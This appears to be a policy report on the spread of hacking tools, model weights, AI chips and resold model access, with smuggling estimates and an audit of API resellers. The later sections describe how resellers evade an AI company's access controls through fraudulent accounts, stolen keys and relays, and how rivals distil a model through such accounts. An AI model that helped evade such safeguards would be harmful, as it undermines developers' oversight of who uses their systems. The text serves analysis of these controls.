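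Trenchant kept its sensitive code on a network with no internet connection, but Williams had access and copied the code to a portable drive. When the company learned in October 2024 that a foreign broker had one of its components, it put him in charge of the investigation. He kept selling, and signed another contract in June 2025, days before he met the FBI to discuss the theft. According to Zero Day, prosecutors said he earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant during the period of the thefts.

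The financial harm is uncertain. Williams told the FBI that two of the tools were worth about $35 million, and prosecutors sought that much in restitution. The court ordered $11.3 million.

Some evidence suggests that the tools spread further. According to Hansen's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*, the US Treasury said that Operation Zero sold them to "at least one unauthorized user". Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to the Russians. His lawyer argued that prosecutors had no evidence that Williams knew or intended that Operation Zero would resell the tools to a government.

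The evidence for a link to later attacks is much weaker. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 iPhone exploits. Google first saw a surveillance company's customer using parts of it in February 2025. A suspected Russian espionage group used it against Ukrainians that summer, and by the end of the year criminals operating from China were using it to steal cryptocurrency. Franceschi-Bicchierai's *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence* (2026) cites two former L3Harris employees who said Trenchant had developed at least part of the kit. But Google could not determine how the kit spread, and no public evidence shows that Williams sold it.

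Trenchant's access policy excluded most buyers, which gave Operation Zero a reason to pay an insider. But selling the exploits openly would have given more people access to them, at least until software makers patched the flaws. The case is better evidence of weak internal security than of harm from restricting sales.

### The Wassenaar control on intrusion software

Governments have also tried to license exports of hacking tools. In December 2013 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on controls related to "intrusion software", which evades a device's defences to extract data or change how its programs run. They mainly wanted to limit sales of spyware to repressive governments. The controls covered products for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

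Security researchers objected most strongly to the control on development technology. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes an exploit to prove it is real, then explains it to a software maker in another country. Read broadly, the rule made that explanation a controlled export, so the researcher needed a licence before warning the company. The control could also have covered tools that companies use to test their own networks.

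In May 2015 the United States proposed a particularly broad version of the control, but withdrew the proposal after more than 200 public comments, most of them critical. That year Hewlett-Packard pulled out of sponsoring a hacking contest in Japan because of legal uncertainty over the control. In December 2017 Wassenaar's members added exemptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks. By Anderljung and Hazell's test, the US proposal would have been badly targeted, because honest researchers would have applied for licences and criminals would have ignored the rule.

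The control's effect on spyware is harder to judge. Italy gave the spyware maker Hacking Team a broad export licence, then revoked it in 2016, after hackers published the company's internal files. The licence allowed the company's continued sales, so they are poor evidence of what stricter licensing could achieve.

### Unlicensed copies of Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike, a commercial program first developed in 2012, imitates an attacker so that companies can test their defences. Criminals and state hacking groups use cracked copies, usually of older versions. Microsoft says that attackers used a cracked copy against Ireland's health service in 2021, and that hackers used such copies to try to infect roughly 1.5 million devices over two years.

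In April 2023 Microsoft, Cobalt Strike's owner Fortra and a health-sector security group obtained a court order allowing them to seize internet domains connected with the program's abuse, according to SANS's *Microsoft, Health-ISAC, and Fortra Aim to Thwart Misuse of Cobalt Strike* (2023). Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* reports that in June 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency led an operation that took hundreds of illegal installations offline. By early 2025, the number of unauthorised copies observed in use had fallen by 80 per cent over two years, according to Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike*.

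The figure comes from the company that sells the program and helped run the campaign. It includes only copies that investigators could see, so it would also fall if criminals became better at hiding them. It does not measure how many criminals switched to similar tools, some of which are free.

The campaign probably made cracked copies harder to use. An attacker needs a server that stays in contact with the victim's computers, and investigators can find that server and ask its host to shut it down without having to recover every copy of the program. Enforcement against copyable software can therefore work when using the software requires something visible that authorities can take away. PGP had no such requirement because it ran on the user's own computer.

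### Which comparisons hold for model weights

| Technology | Authorised holders | How others got copies | Does a leaked copy lose value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong encryption | Anyone in the United States | Downloads, printed books and foreign products | Hardly, if the encryption is strong |
| NSA tools | The agency and some contractors | An unexplained leak, and possibly capture during use | Yes, as users install patches |
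| Trenchant's exploits | The company, the US government and select allies | Theft by a manager | Yes, unless someone updates them |
| Cobalt Strike | Paying customers | Cracked copies | Partly, as defenders learn to detect old versions |
| Withheld model weights | The developer and any company hosting the model | Theft or an insider leak | Slowly, as better models appear |

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that open-weight models resemble encryption more than centrifuges because their files spread instantly. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) notes that AI and cryptography both run on general-purpose hardware, have many legitimate uses, and can protect as well as harm. It treats the difficulty of controlling encryption and security tools through the Wassenaar Arrangement as a warning for AI policy.

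Model weights most resemble encryption when their developer has already published them. Withheld weights are closer to the NSA's or Trenchant's tools in how many parties hold them. The methods behind strong encryption were public, so foreign programmers could write their own versions cheaply, but knowing how a model works is much less useful without the data and computing power to train it. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) notes that stolen weights could in some cases give a thief full use of a model for a tiny fraction of its training cost. This cost difference gives outsiders a strong reason to steal the weights, but it also means that secrecy can delay them more.

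Foreign substitutes are also weaker than they were for encryption. Woodward and Rogoyski report a July 2026 test in which the open-weight model Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models achieved it on an average of about 20. The testers had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have had the same capability, but a thief with the weights could also remove many safeguards. The test therefore suggests that withholding weights kept this capability from outsiders at that time, though Woodward and Rogoyski say the gap is narrowing.

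Restricting access to a few people did not protect Trenchant, because one of them was dishonest. Copying an AI model's weights need not be much harder than copying exploits. At four bits per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take up about 1.4 terabytes and fit on a portable drive. Limits on how much data can leave a secure network might stop a thief from sending such a file over the internet, but they would not stop a manager who can carry a drive out of the building. The thief would still need the computing power to run the model, and authorities could try to restrict that, much as investigators shut down the servers behind cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. This approach would not work for smaller models that run on ordinary computers.

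The comparison with exploits is weakest on whether a leaked copy loses value. A patch can disable an exploit on every device that installs it, however many people have the code. But an exploit can lose its value slowly. In January 2024, Apple fixed one of the main flaws that the Coruna kit exploited, but attackers were still using the kit against people with older software almost two years later.

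No patch can disable a stolen model. It may become less useful for hacking as defenders fix the flaws it can find, but whoever holds it can also use it to search for new ones. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that leading models may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. Software updates offer no protection if the danger is that the model can help someone make a weapon.

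## Estimates of how many restricted AI chips reach China

A thief who copies a very large AI model still needs powerful chips to run it, and a developer needs many more to train a comparable one. To keep the best of these chips out of China, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of chips above certain technical limits in October 2022 and tightened the limits in October 2023. Nvidia, the US company that designs most of the chips smugglers carry, developed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the rules. In April 2025 Commerce required a licence for the H20 as well, but the government lifted that restriction in July.

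*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the most detailed public estimate of the smuggling. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, not computing power that Chinese companies rented abroad, which US rules generally allowed at the time.

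### Two ways to count the same chips

Epoch AI made two separate estimates of how many chips are smuggled into China, one based on chips leaving the lawful supply chain and the other on chips reaching buyers there.

The diversion estimate starts with a list of cases from 2024 and 2025 in indictments and news investigations, excluding attempts known to have failed. The cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them make up almost 90 per cent of that computing power. One is the prosecution of people linked to the US server maker Super Micro. The other concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found only about 86,000 of them in its inspections, and Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as possible diversion.

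The researchers then assumed that about 80 per cent of the list was accurate, to allow for false or exaggerated reports. They also allowed for chips that never reached China. For Super Micro, they counted between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers in the indictment, and for Megaspeed, anything from none to all of the missing chips.

Finally, they divided by the share of smuggling that had come to light. They estimated this detection rate at 25 per cent, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent, although a footnote gives the upper end as 60 per cent. They based the figure on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, where investigators detect about 25 per cent and 33 per cent of cases respectively. Epoch AI expects a higher rate than for drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender can expose earlier shipments. The resulting diversion estimate has a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents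 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 vendors for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025. It usually assumed that each sold 204 to 12,000 chips a year. It also assumed that about 82 per cent of the trade goes through these vendors, and added chips to account for the rest.

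If 75 vendors each sold 1,600 chips, for example, they would sell 120,000 in total, and the whole trade would be about 146,000 chips. The full calculation for both years gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Vendor counts are weak evidence because a shop may advertise chips it doesn't have and several brokers may offer the same batch.

To combine the two estimates, the researchers repeatedly drew a random total from each and averaged the pair, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. Averaging narrows the range because a very high draw from one estimate is usually paired with a moderate draw from the other. It also raises the median because both estimates have a long tail of very high values.

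The narrower range is justified only if the two methods' errors are independent. But several brokers appear in both sets of cases, and both methods depend on what journalists managed to find, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than the published interval.

### How much depends on the detection rate

A simplified version of the diversion calculation shows why the range is so wide. Take the midpoint of Epoch AI's range for Super Micro (106,000 H100-equivalents), the midpoint for Megaspeed (56,000) and everything from the smaller cases (30,000). Reducing the sum by a fifth for inaccurate reports leaves roughly 150,000. The total then depends on what fraction of all smuggling those 150,000 represent:

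| Assumed detection rate | Estimated total, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

The highest total is eight times the lowest, although the evidence is the same in every row. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, and the rates for tax evasion and fraud may be a poor guide to it.

The estimated total also depends heavily on how many of the missing chips in the Megaspeed case went to China. At a detection rate of 25 per cent, the total would be about 435,000 if none did and about 790,000 if all did. Because there are so few large cases, discovering one more scheme the size of Super Micro's would raise the count of allegedly diverted chips by half. It would not necessarily raise the estimated total, because some of the smuggling that the researchers had assumed was hidden would now be known.

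### How independent the other estimates are

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, published an earlier estimate in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). It put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at about 140,000, and said that the real figure could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended that work into 2025 and reached a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. The intervals in this table, all from Epoch AI, are 90 per cent intervals:

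| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk, using CNAS for 2024 | 2024–2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates agree fairly well on the number of chips but less well on their total computing power. Epoch AI assumed that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newest generation, Blackwell, which includes the B200, while ChinaTalk assumed that more were older H100s. For 2025 alone, Epoch AI's chip count is 30 per cent higher than ChinaTalk's, but its estimate of total computing power is 54 per cent higher.

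The three estimates share sources, so their agreement confirms less than it appears to. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and based its 2025 figure on it. Epoch AI's resale estimate uses CNAS's vendor counts and most of its sales volumes. CNAS and Epoch AI also cite some of the same deals, including an order for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million. If journalists overstated these deals, all three estimates would be too high. Epoch AI's diversion count is the most independent part, because much of it comes from indictments filed after the CNAS study.

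CNAS researchers collected separate evidence by searching three Chinese online marketplaces. They found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but they called these data patchy and probably unreliable. One Chinese start-up founder guessed in 2024 that the country had more than 100,000 H100s. Neither figure comes from an inspection of chips.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power smuggled into China tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The number of chips rose by only two thirds, so the growth came mostly from more powerful chips. This fits the prediction that smugglers favour the most powerful goods, but lawful buyers were also moving to Blackwell chips in 2025.

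### The Super Micro prosecution

The largest case in the diversion count is the server prosecution described earlier. The three defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters that prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which said it had cooperated with investigators.

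The alleged scheme used a real order for each shipment. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that Liaw and Chang told executives of a company in Southeast Asia which servers to buy. False documents named that company as the final user. The servers often went from assembly in the United States to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan, and then to the buyer. A shipping firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

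In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance staff went to inspect the equipment and recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say the staff were looking at non-working replicas. Before a later Commerce Department inspection, a surveillance camera recorded Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto replicas. Prosecutors also allege that Sun answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

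Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang is still at large.

Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but not of how large it was. The indictment alleges that most of the $2.5 billion of servers went to China, but the only dated figure is the $510 million. If only the $510 million of servers arrived, the case would account for about 29,000 H100-equivalents at the average price in Epoch AI's table, instead of 141,000.

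### Other cases and the new licence rule

EconoTimes describes four US prosecutions besides the Super Micro case. Together, the five cases involve 14 defendants. In Tampa, prosecutors allege that a property company that had completed no deals bought chips for China. In Houston, they allege that a warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with those of an invented brand, SANDKYAN. The outcomes so far include guilty pleas and judgments, and in one case a court excluded key evidence. Prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in August 2026 and alleged that 74 of 130 servers had entered China.

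The Megaspeed case is at a much earlier stage. The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to sell them US technology. In the listing, the department cited a significant risk of diversion but did not say that any had taken place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Megaspeed says it follows US export rules, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce Department blacklists Megaspeed hours after Nvidia restores CEO* (2026).

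Commerce began looking into Megaspeed in 2024, about two years before the listing. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the inquiry stalled after Nvidia's lawyer contacted investigators. Most of that account comes from unnamed officials, and Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book" (Public Trust Tracker, *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*, 2026). Such delays make the detection rate harder to estimate, because officials may know of large schemes that the public doesn't know about.

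Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia's chips into China, but said the company had complied with the controls (Mollman, 2026, in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (NPR, 2026) reports that he had not acknowledged the smuggling before. His testimony makes it harder to dispute that large servers reach China, but he gave no figure that could narrow the estimates.

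Many of the alleged routes ran through Southeast Asia. In a Los Angeles case, the shipping papers named Malaysia or Singapore and looked valid because exports to those countries did not require a licence at the time. A new licence requirement for these two countries and three others, which took effect on 19 November 2026, is meant to close this route. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States if certain reports are filed. The notice introducing the requirement also formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, earlier worldwide chip controls that the government never enforced.

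A licence requirement might not have stopped the alleged Super Micro scheme, because the false papers named a real company with real orders. Smugglers could also move to a country not on the list, although Commerce can add countries. The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect on smuggling.

### Money and methods for enforcement

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces the controls, had a total budget of $191 million in mid-2025, according to CNAS. About $55 million of that went to export enforcement. CNAS estimated that smugglers had profited by about $140 million from three reported deals. It also noted that the enforcement budget had shrunk in real terms even as the bureau took on more work. The White House had asked Congress to raise the total budget to $313 million for 2026.

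CNAS argued that more enforcement could pay for itself, because several of the 2024 cases could each have brought penalties of more than $200 million. That depends on whether the government can collect the penalties. An established manufacturer can pay a large fine, but a shell company set up for one shipment may have nothing left to seize.

CNAS also proposed rewards for whistleblowers. A similar programme helped the US financial regulator obtain at least $7 billion in penalties between 2011 and 2024. Rewards suit this kind of smuggling because insiders know things that inspectors can't see. In the Super Micro case, for example, a warehouse worker who unpacked replicas would have known more than the auditors who counted them.

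Another proposal is for chip designers to add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. A replica could not pass such a test, so the inspectors would have been much harder to fool. The software would also improve the estimates, because officials would learn which chips had stopped reporting and who had bought them. But a chip that stopped reporting would not necessarily be in China, since owners also switch chips off or keep them in storage.

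CNAS's other proposals would require companies to tell the government whenever a controlled chip is exported or changes hands, make suppliers check their customers more thoroughly, and have intelligence agencies share what they know about smugglers. The reporting requirement would help trace a chip through several owners. None of the three proposals would work well if the first buyer lied and nobody checked.

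### The H20 months as a test

The H20 restriction of April to July 2025 looks like a natural experiment, because the US government stopped legal sales of a popular chip to China and then allowed them again. The *Financial Times* reported that sellers in China sold more than $1 billion of smuggled AI chips over those three months. One seller, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million. If smuggling jumped because Chinese companies could no longer buy the H20, this would be direct evidence that a tighter rule can expand the black market.

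There is no comparable figure for the three months before April, so the $1 billion in sales may not be an increase. The alleged Super Micro scheme was already running by then. According to China Economic Review, prosecutors date it to around October 2023, the month when Commerce tightened the general limits. The $510 million of servers that prosecutors trace to April and May 2025 may also be part of the $1 billion.

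Better chips were reaching the market at the same time. Epoch AI notes that the Super Micro indictment describes diversions of the B200 starting in April, and that the *Financial Times* found the B200 to be the most sought-after chip. Selling the B200 to China always required a licence, so some buyers would have wanted smuggled ones even if the H20 had stayed available.

Epoch AI's quarterly figures cannot settle the matter. Its model allows each vendor to sell more during the months when the United States restricted H20 sales to China, so any rise in the figures partly reflects that assumption. Demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall when the United States lifted the restriction, which suggests that some buyers had treated them as a replacement for the H20. But the Chinese government then restricted H20 imports, and it is unclear whether illicit sales recovered.

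The H20 ban also ended far more legal trade, by value, than the reported illegal sales could have replaced. Chinese buyers had imported almost $18 billion of H20s between the chip's launch in 2024 and the ban, or about $3.6 billion a quarter if spread evenly over five quarters. Even if the ban caused all of the $1 billion in smuggling, those sales would have replaced less than a third of the lost spending. But some companies may have had enough H20s in stock to wait, so a longer ban could have led to more smuggling.

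### What smuggled chips cost

Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, though some deals fall outside that range. In one case, chips worth about $50 million at the manufacturer's price sold for $103 million, a little over twice as much. In another, $180 million of chips sold for $230 million, about 1.3 times as much.

These prices confirm that the controls make chips more expensive. A company with a fixed budget that pays 1.5 to 2 times as much gets a third to a half fewer chips. The premium also implies an upper limit on the share of shipments that the authorities intercept. By the price formula for illegal goods, smugglers can lose at most half of their shipments and still break even if they charge twice the lawful price, and at most a third if they charge 1.5 times that price. The real share must be lower, because the premium also has to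 cover bribes, false papers and profits.

CNAS cites a September 2024 *Financial Times* article whose headline reported that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. This conflicts with other price evidence that smuggled chips were scarce and expensive, which should have made rents higher. The low rents might instead reflect older chips that Chinese companies had bought lawfully, or data centres with too few customers.

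### How much the controls still reduce access

CNAS concluded that smuggling probably undermines the controls significantly, and Epoch AI's later figures strengthen that case. If a third of China's AI computing power is smuggled, China has 50 per cent more than it would have with perfect enforcement. At the upper end of the estimate, smugglers supply more than lawful imports and domestic factories combined. Chinese developers also have good reason to want foreign chips, since CNAS found that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China were trained on Chinese chips.

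The H20 imports allow a rough version of the other comparison, with a world in which Chinese companies could buy freely. Chinese buyers spent almost $18 billion on H20s and received about 220,000 H100-equivalents. At $25,000 per H100, roughly the manufacturer's price in one of Epoch AI's cases, the same money would have bought about 720,000. The difference of about 500,000 is not far below the median estimate for all smuggling.

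The smuggled chips would also have cost less without the controls. If buyers paid 1.5 to 2 times the lawful price for 660,000 H100-equivalents, the same money would have bought another 330,000 to 660,000. With both effects combined, Chinese buyers could have had about 0.8 to 1.2 million more H100-equivalents for the same money, on top of a total of roughly two million. They would probably also have spent more, because better chips would have been worth buying in larger numbers.

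This is a rough calculation. The H20's fast memory makes it more useful for running models than its H100-equivalent figure suggests, and Nvidia might not have had enough H100s to sell. Chinese companies would also have bought fewer domestic chips without the controls. Still, smuggling would have to be far larger than the median estimate to offset the drop in legal sales, so the controls have very likely left China with less computing power than it would otherwise have.

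The reduction may not have affected the buyers who worried Washington most, since a military laboratory could have paid twice the price for a few thousand chips. The reported order for 2,400 H100s was for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances, but the estimates do not identify most of the chips' users.

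## Studies of the market in resold access to AI models

Chinese developers can also use American AI chips without importing them, by sending requests to models that run on them abroad. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its models in mainland China, so many developers there buy access from resellers. Outsiders can study this trade more directly than chip smuggling, because anyone can buy from a reseller and test the responses.

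### How Anthropic blocks users in China

Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, considers Anthropic's regional block the most rigorous of any AI company's. To open an account, a customer needs a phone number, an overseas credit card and a matching billing address. The ownership rule of September 2025 closed a gap that had let overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies keep their access. Anthropic added identity checks in April 2026. A face that matches an official document should be much harder to fake than a phone number or an address.

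According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company can ask for identification when its systems detect signs of abuse, such as resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. It doesn't check everyone, and Qian reached Claude from mainland China without triggering a check. One user's experience proves little, but this approach will miss people whose activity doesn't look suspicious.

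Chinese authorities have mostly tolerated unregistered resellers, though Qian notes that larger ones run more risk. That tolerance may be changing, as in June 2026 China's Ministry of State Security warned that some resellers had weak security and increased the risk of "illicit data trading", according to The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026). MLex's *China turns AI scrutiny to gateways connecting users to models* (2026) described the warning as a sign that Beijing was extending its scrutiny to companies that connect users with AI models.

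### Transfer stations

Chinese developers call a reseller's server a transfer station. It sits outside China, receives a customer's requests, forwards them to the model through the reseller's own accounts and returns the answers. The customer pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. Lawful companies such as OpenRouter also pass requests to many models, but they have open agreements with the models' developers.

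Qian describes a supply chain in which most participants never deal with each other directly. Some businesses supply accounts, phone numbers, payment cards and, where necessary, identities. Others run the transfer stations and replace accounts before Anthropic bans them. Their customers include developers, companies that build the model into their own products, and smaller resellers on the shopping site Taobao. Almost nobody runs the whole chain, so a ban on one operator leaves its suppliers and customers free to find another.

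Qian relied on public discussions, informal conversations and desk research, but a later technical survey supports Qian's general account. Markovic (2026) reports in *80,000 relay servers help users in China* that the security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relay servers in eight days of scanning data, and later more than 80,000. Most of the first group used one of two free programs by the same developer. The newer program had 26 commercial sponsors, including 15 sellers of model access, seven sellers of internet connections that look like home users' and two sellers of accounts. Qian describes much the same specialised businesses.

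The relays in Team Cymru's first count were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11 per cent of them. Known chip smuggling is far more concentrated, with two cases dominating Epoch AI's list. Closing one relay therefore has almost no effect on the supply of resold access, while breaking up one large smuggling scheme may remove a noticeable share of the supply of smuggled chips.

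The number of users is hard to estimate from the number of relays. In one cluster, Team Cymru saw more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connect to 304 relays, or about 13 addresses per relay. At that rate, 80,000 relays would serve roughly a million addresses. But the cluster may not be typical, a whole office can share one address, and one customer may use several relays. Some developers also run a relay only for themselves, to keep their data away from resellers.

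### Why resold access is so cheap

Resellers usually charge one yuan for usage that officially costs a dollar. Qian puts the usual discount at 70 to 90 per cent. Smuggled chips, by contrast, sell above the lawful price, as theory predicts for a restricted good. Resellers of Claude must therefore be getting access for less than the official price, delivering something worse, or earning money in another way, and Qian found accounts of all three.

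Some of the cheap supply comes from Anthropic's own offers. Resellers open many accounts to collect the free credit for new users, buy other customers' unused allowances, exploit discounts for companies and universities, and split a $200 subscription among several people. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation of the market, describes abuse of free trials, and Team Cymru found that the newer relay program can turn subscriptions into API access. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational and start-up accounts because resellers and others often exploited those accounts. These practices are well documented, but nobody has measured how much each contributes to the discount.

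Subscriptions alone could explain a very low resale price. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that heavy use of a $200 subscription would cost $2,000 if billed per request. A reseller who sold all of that use at 10 per cent of the official price would recover the $200. Anthropic's flat price normally works because most subscribers use much less than their limit, but a reseller can use the account all day.

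Anthropic says resellers also use stolen payment cards and stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software. Key theft is well documented. In one case, criminals used a company's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so the provider's records would at first have linked the attacks to that company. But those criminals wanted the key for hacking rather than resale, and Qian found it hard to verify how much of the resale market depends on theft.

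The discount can also be smaller than it looks. AI companies bill by the token, a fragment of text, and charge much less for text that their servers have recently processed for the same account. A reseller who keeps switching accounts loses this saving. If a customer pays 10 per cent of the official price per token, but the reseller bills for three times as many full-price tokens as the AI company would, the customer really pays 30 per cent of the official price. Some resellers may inflate the count on purpose, but customers can't easily tell.

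Qian's most serious suggestion is that resellers sell records of their customers' requests and the model's answers. A record of Claude solving a real programming problem is useful for training another model. In May 2026 Qian called this practice unverified, although Chinese developers had said it happened and datasets of Claude's answers were circulating with no clear source. Anthropic reported in September that the Chinese AI company SenseTime had bought such records from data vendors. That is stronger evidence that the trade exists, but nobody has yet published how much the records earn, so it isn't known whether that income pays for the resellers' discounts.

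### The CISPA audit

Researchers have tested only one of these explanations, the substitution of cheaper models, in any depth. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, looked for unofficial resellers in the code behind academic papers. The team, mostly from CISPA, a German security research centre, started with 2,113 papers with public code from two 2024 conferences. Of these, 92 had code that called language models over the internet, and 21 of the 92 used at least one unofficial reseller. They then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same resellers, and repeated the search until they found no new ones.

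The researchers found 17 services in 187 papers, 116 of which had been accepted by conferences or journals. Most of the papers' authors worked in places with restricted access, such as China. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services. Four of the 17 had shut down by the time the researchers finished writing, so scientists who had used them could no longer repeat their experiments through the same supplier.

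Zhang and colleagues bought access from three of the more popular services between September and December 2025. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developer DeepSeek at each service, which gave 24 combinations, or endpoints. They did not test Claude, and they finished before Anthropic introduced identity checks, so their results are only indirect evidence about the transfer stations that Qian describes.

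To identify the model behind an endpoint, they asked it a set of chosen questions and looked for the closest match among the answers of 60 known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83 per cent) matched a different model from the one advertised:

| Closest match | Endpoints | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The advertised model | 13 | Gemini-2.5-pro at all three services |
| A small open-weight model from another developer | 4 | GPT-4o-mini matched Qwen2.5-7B |
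| An older or simpler model from the same developer | 3 | DeepSeek-Reasoner matched DeepSeek-Chat |
| A larger or newer model from the same developer | 4 | GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5 |

In a controlled trial, the method wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest endpoints. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so chance couldn't explain so many mismatches. But the trial covered only three of the eight models, and the method may be less accurate on the others.

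Several mismatches don't look like ordinary cheating. For example, a reseller would lose money by replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5, whose official price is five times as high. The method may have confused closely related models. However, one service could have profited from a switch, because it charged about seven times the official price for Gemini-2.0-flash, more than the newer model identified by the method would have cost.

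Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model, but scored only about 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a mathematics competition. Qwen2.5-7B, which is similarly small, scored 3.33 per cent on the same test. GLM-4-9B is unlikely to have produced the endpoints' answers unless the services were switching between models.

The largest fall in quality came from endpoints that passed the identity test. On MedQA, a test based on US medical licensing exams, Google's official Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82 per cent of questions correctly, compared with an average of 36.95 per cent through the three resellers. This result comes from three of the 17 resellers, and the fingerprint matched the right model at all three, but Qian cites it as evidence of model swapping across the 17.

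Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have saved money by limiting how long the model could reason before answering. The three scores were within a percentage point of each other, so they probably have a common cause, which could be a shared supplier or a technical fault that cut answers short. Other models did much better on the same test. In the first run, GPT-5-mini scored about 80 per cent through one reseller and 79 per cent through OpenAI.

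The researchers also tested whether the answers from each endpoint followed the same statistical pattern as the official model's. The patterns differed in 40 of 66 comparisons. This is good evidence that the resellers' service was often not equivalent to the official one, but the differences could come from different settings rather than a different model.

Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint matching another model supports a suspicion of substitution but doesn't prove it or show what the seller intended. Passing the tests doesn't prove that a model is genuine either, because a close imitation could pass and a reseller can change models the next day. They also limit their findings on quality and identity to the three services they tested, so the failure of nearly half of these 24 endpoints doesn't mean that nearly half of all resold access is fake.

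The audited services also offered much smaller discounts than Qian's. One charged 9 per cent above the official price for every OpenAI and Google model, and another charged roughly 28 per cent below it. Only one of the listed prices was as much as 70 per cent below the official one. Large discounts may therefore be more typical of Claude, or of 2026, than of resold access in general. Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between price and loss of accuracy, though 24 endpoints are too few to rule one out.

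### Distillation through false accounts

Other AI companies also buy resold access. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using Claude's answers to train their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax made over 13 million of them, Moonshot (the developer of the Kimi models) over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek over 150,000. One reseller's network had more than 20,000 accounts and mixed these exchanges with other customers' requests.

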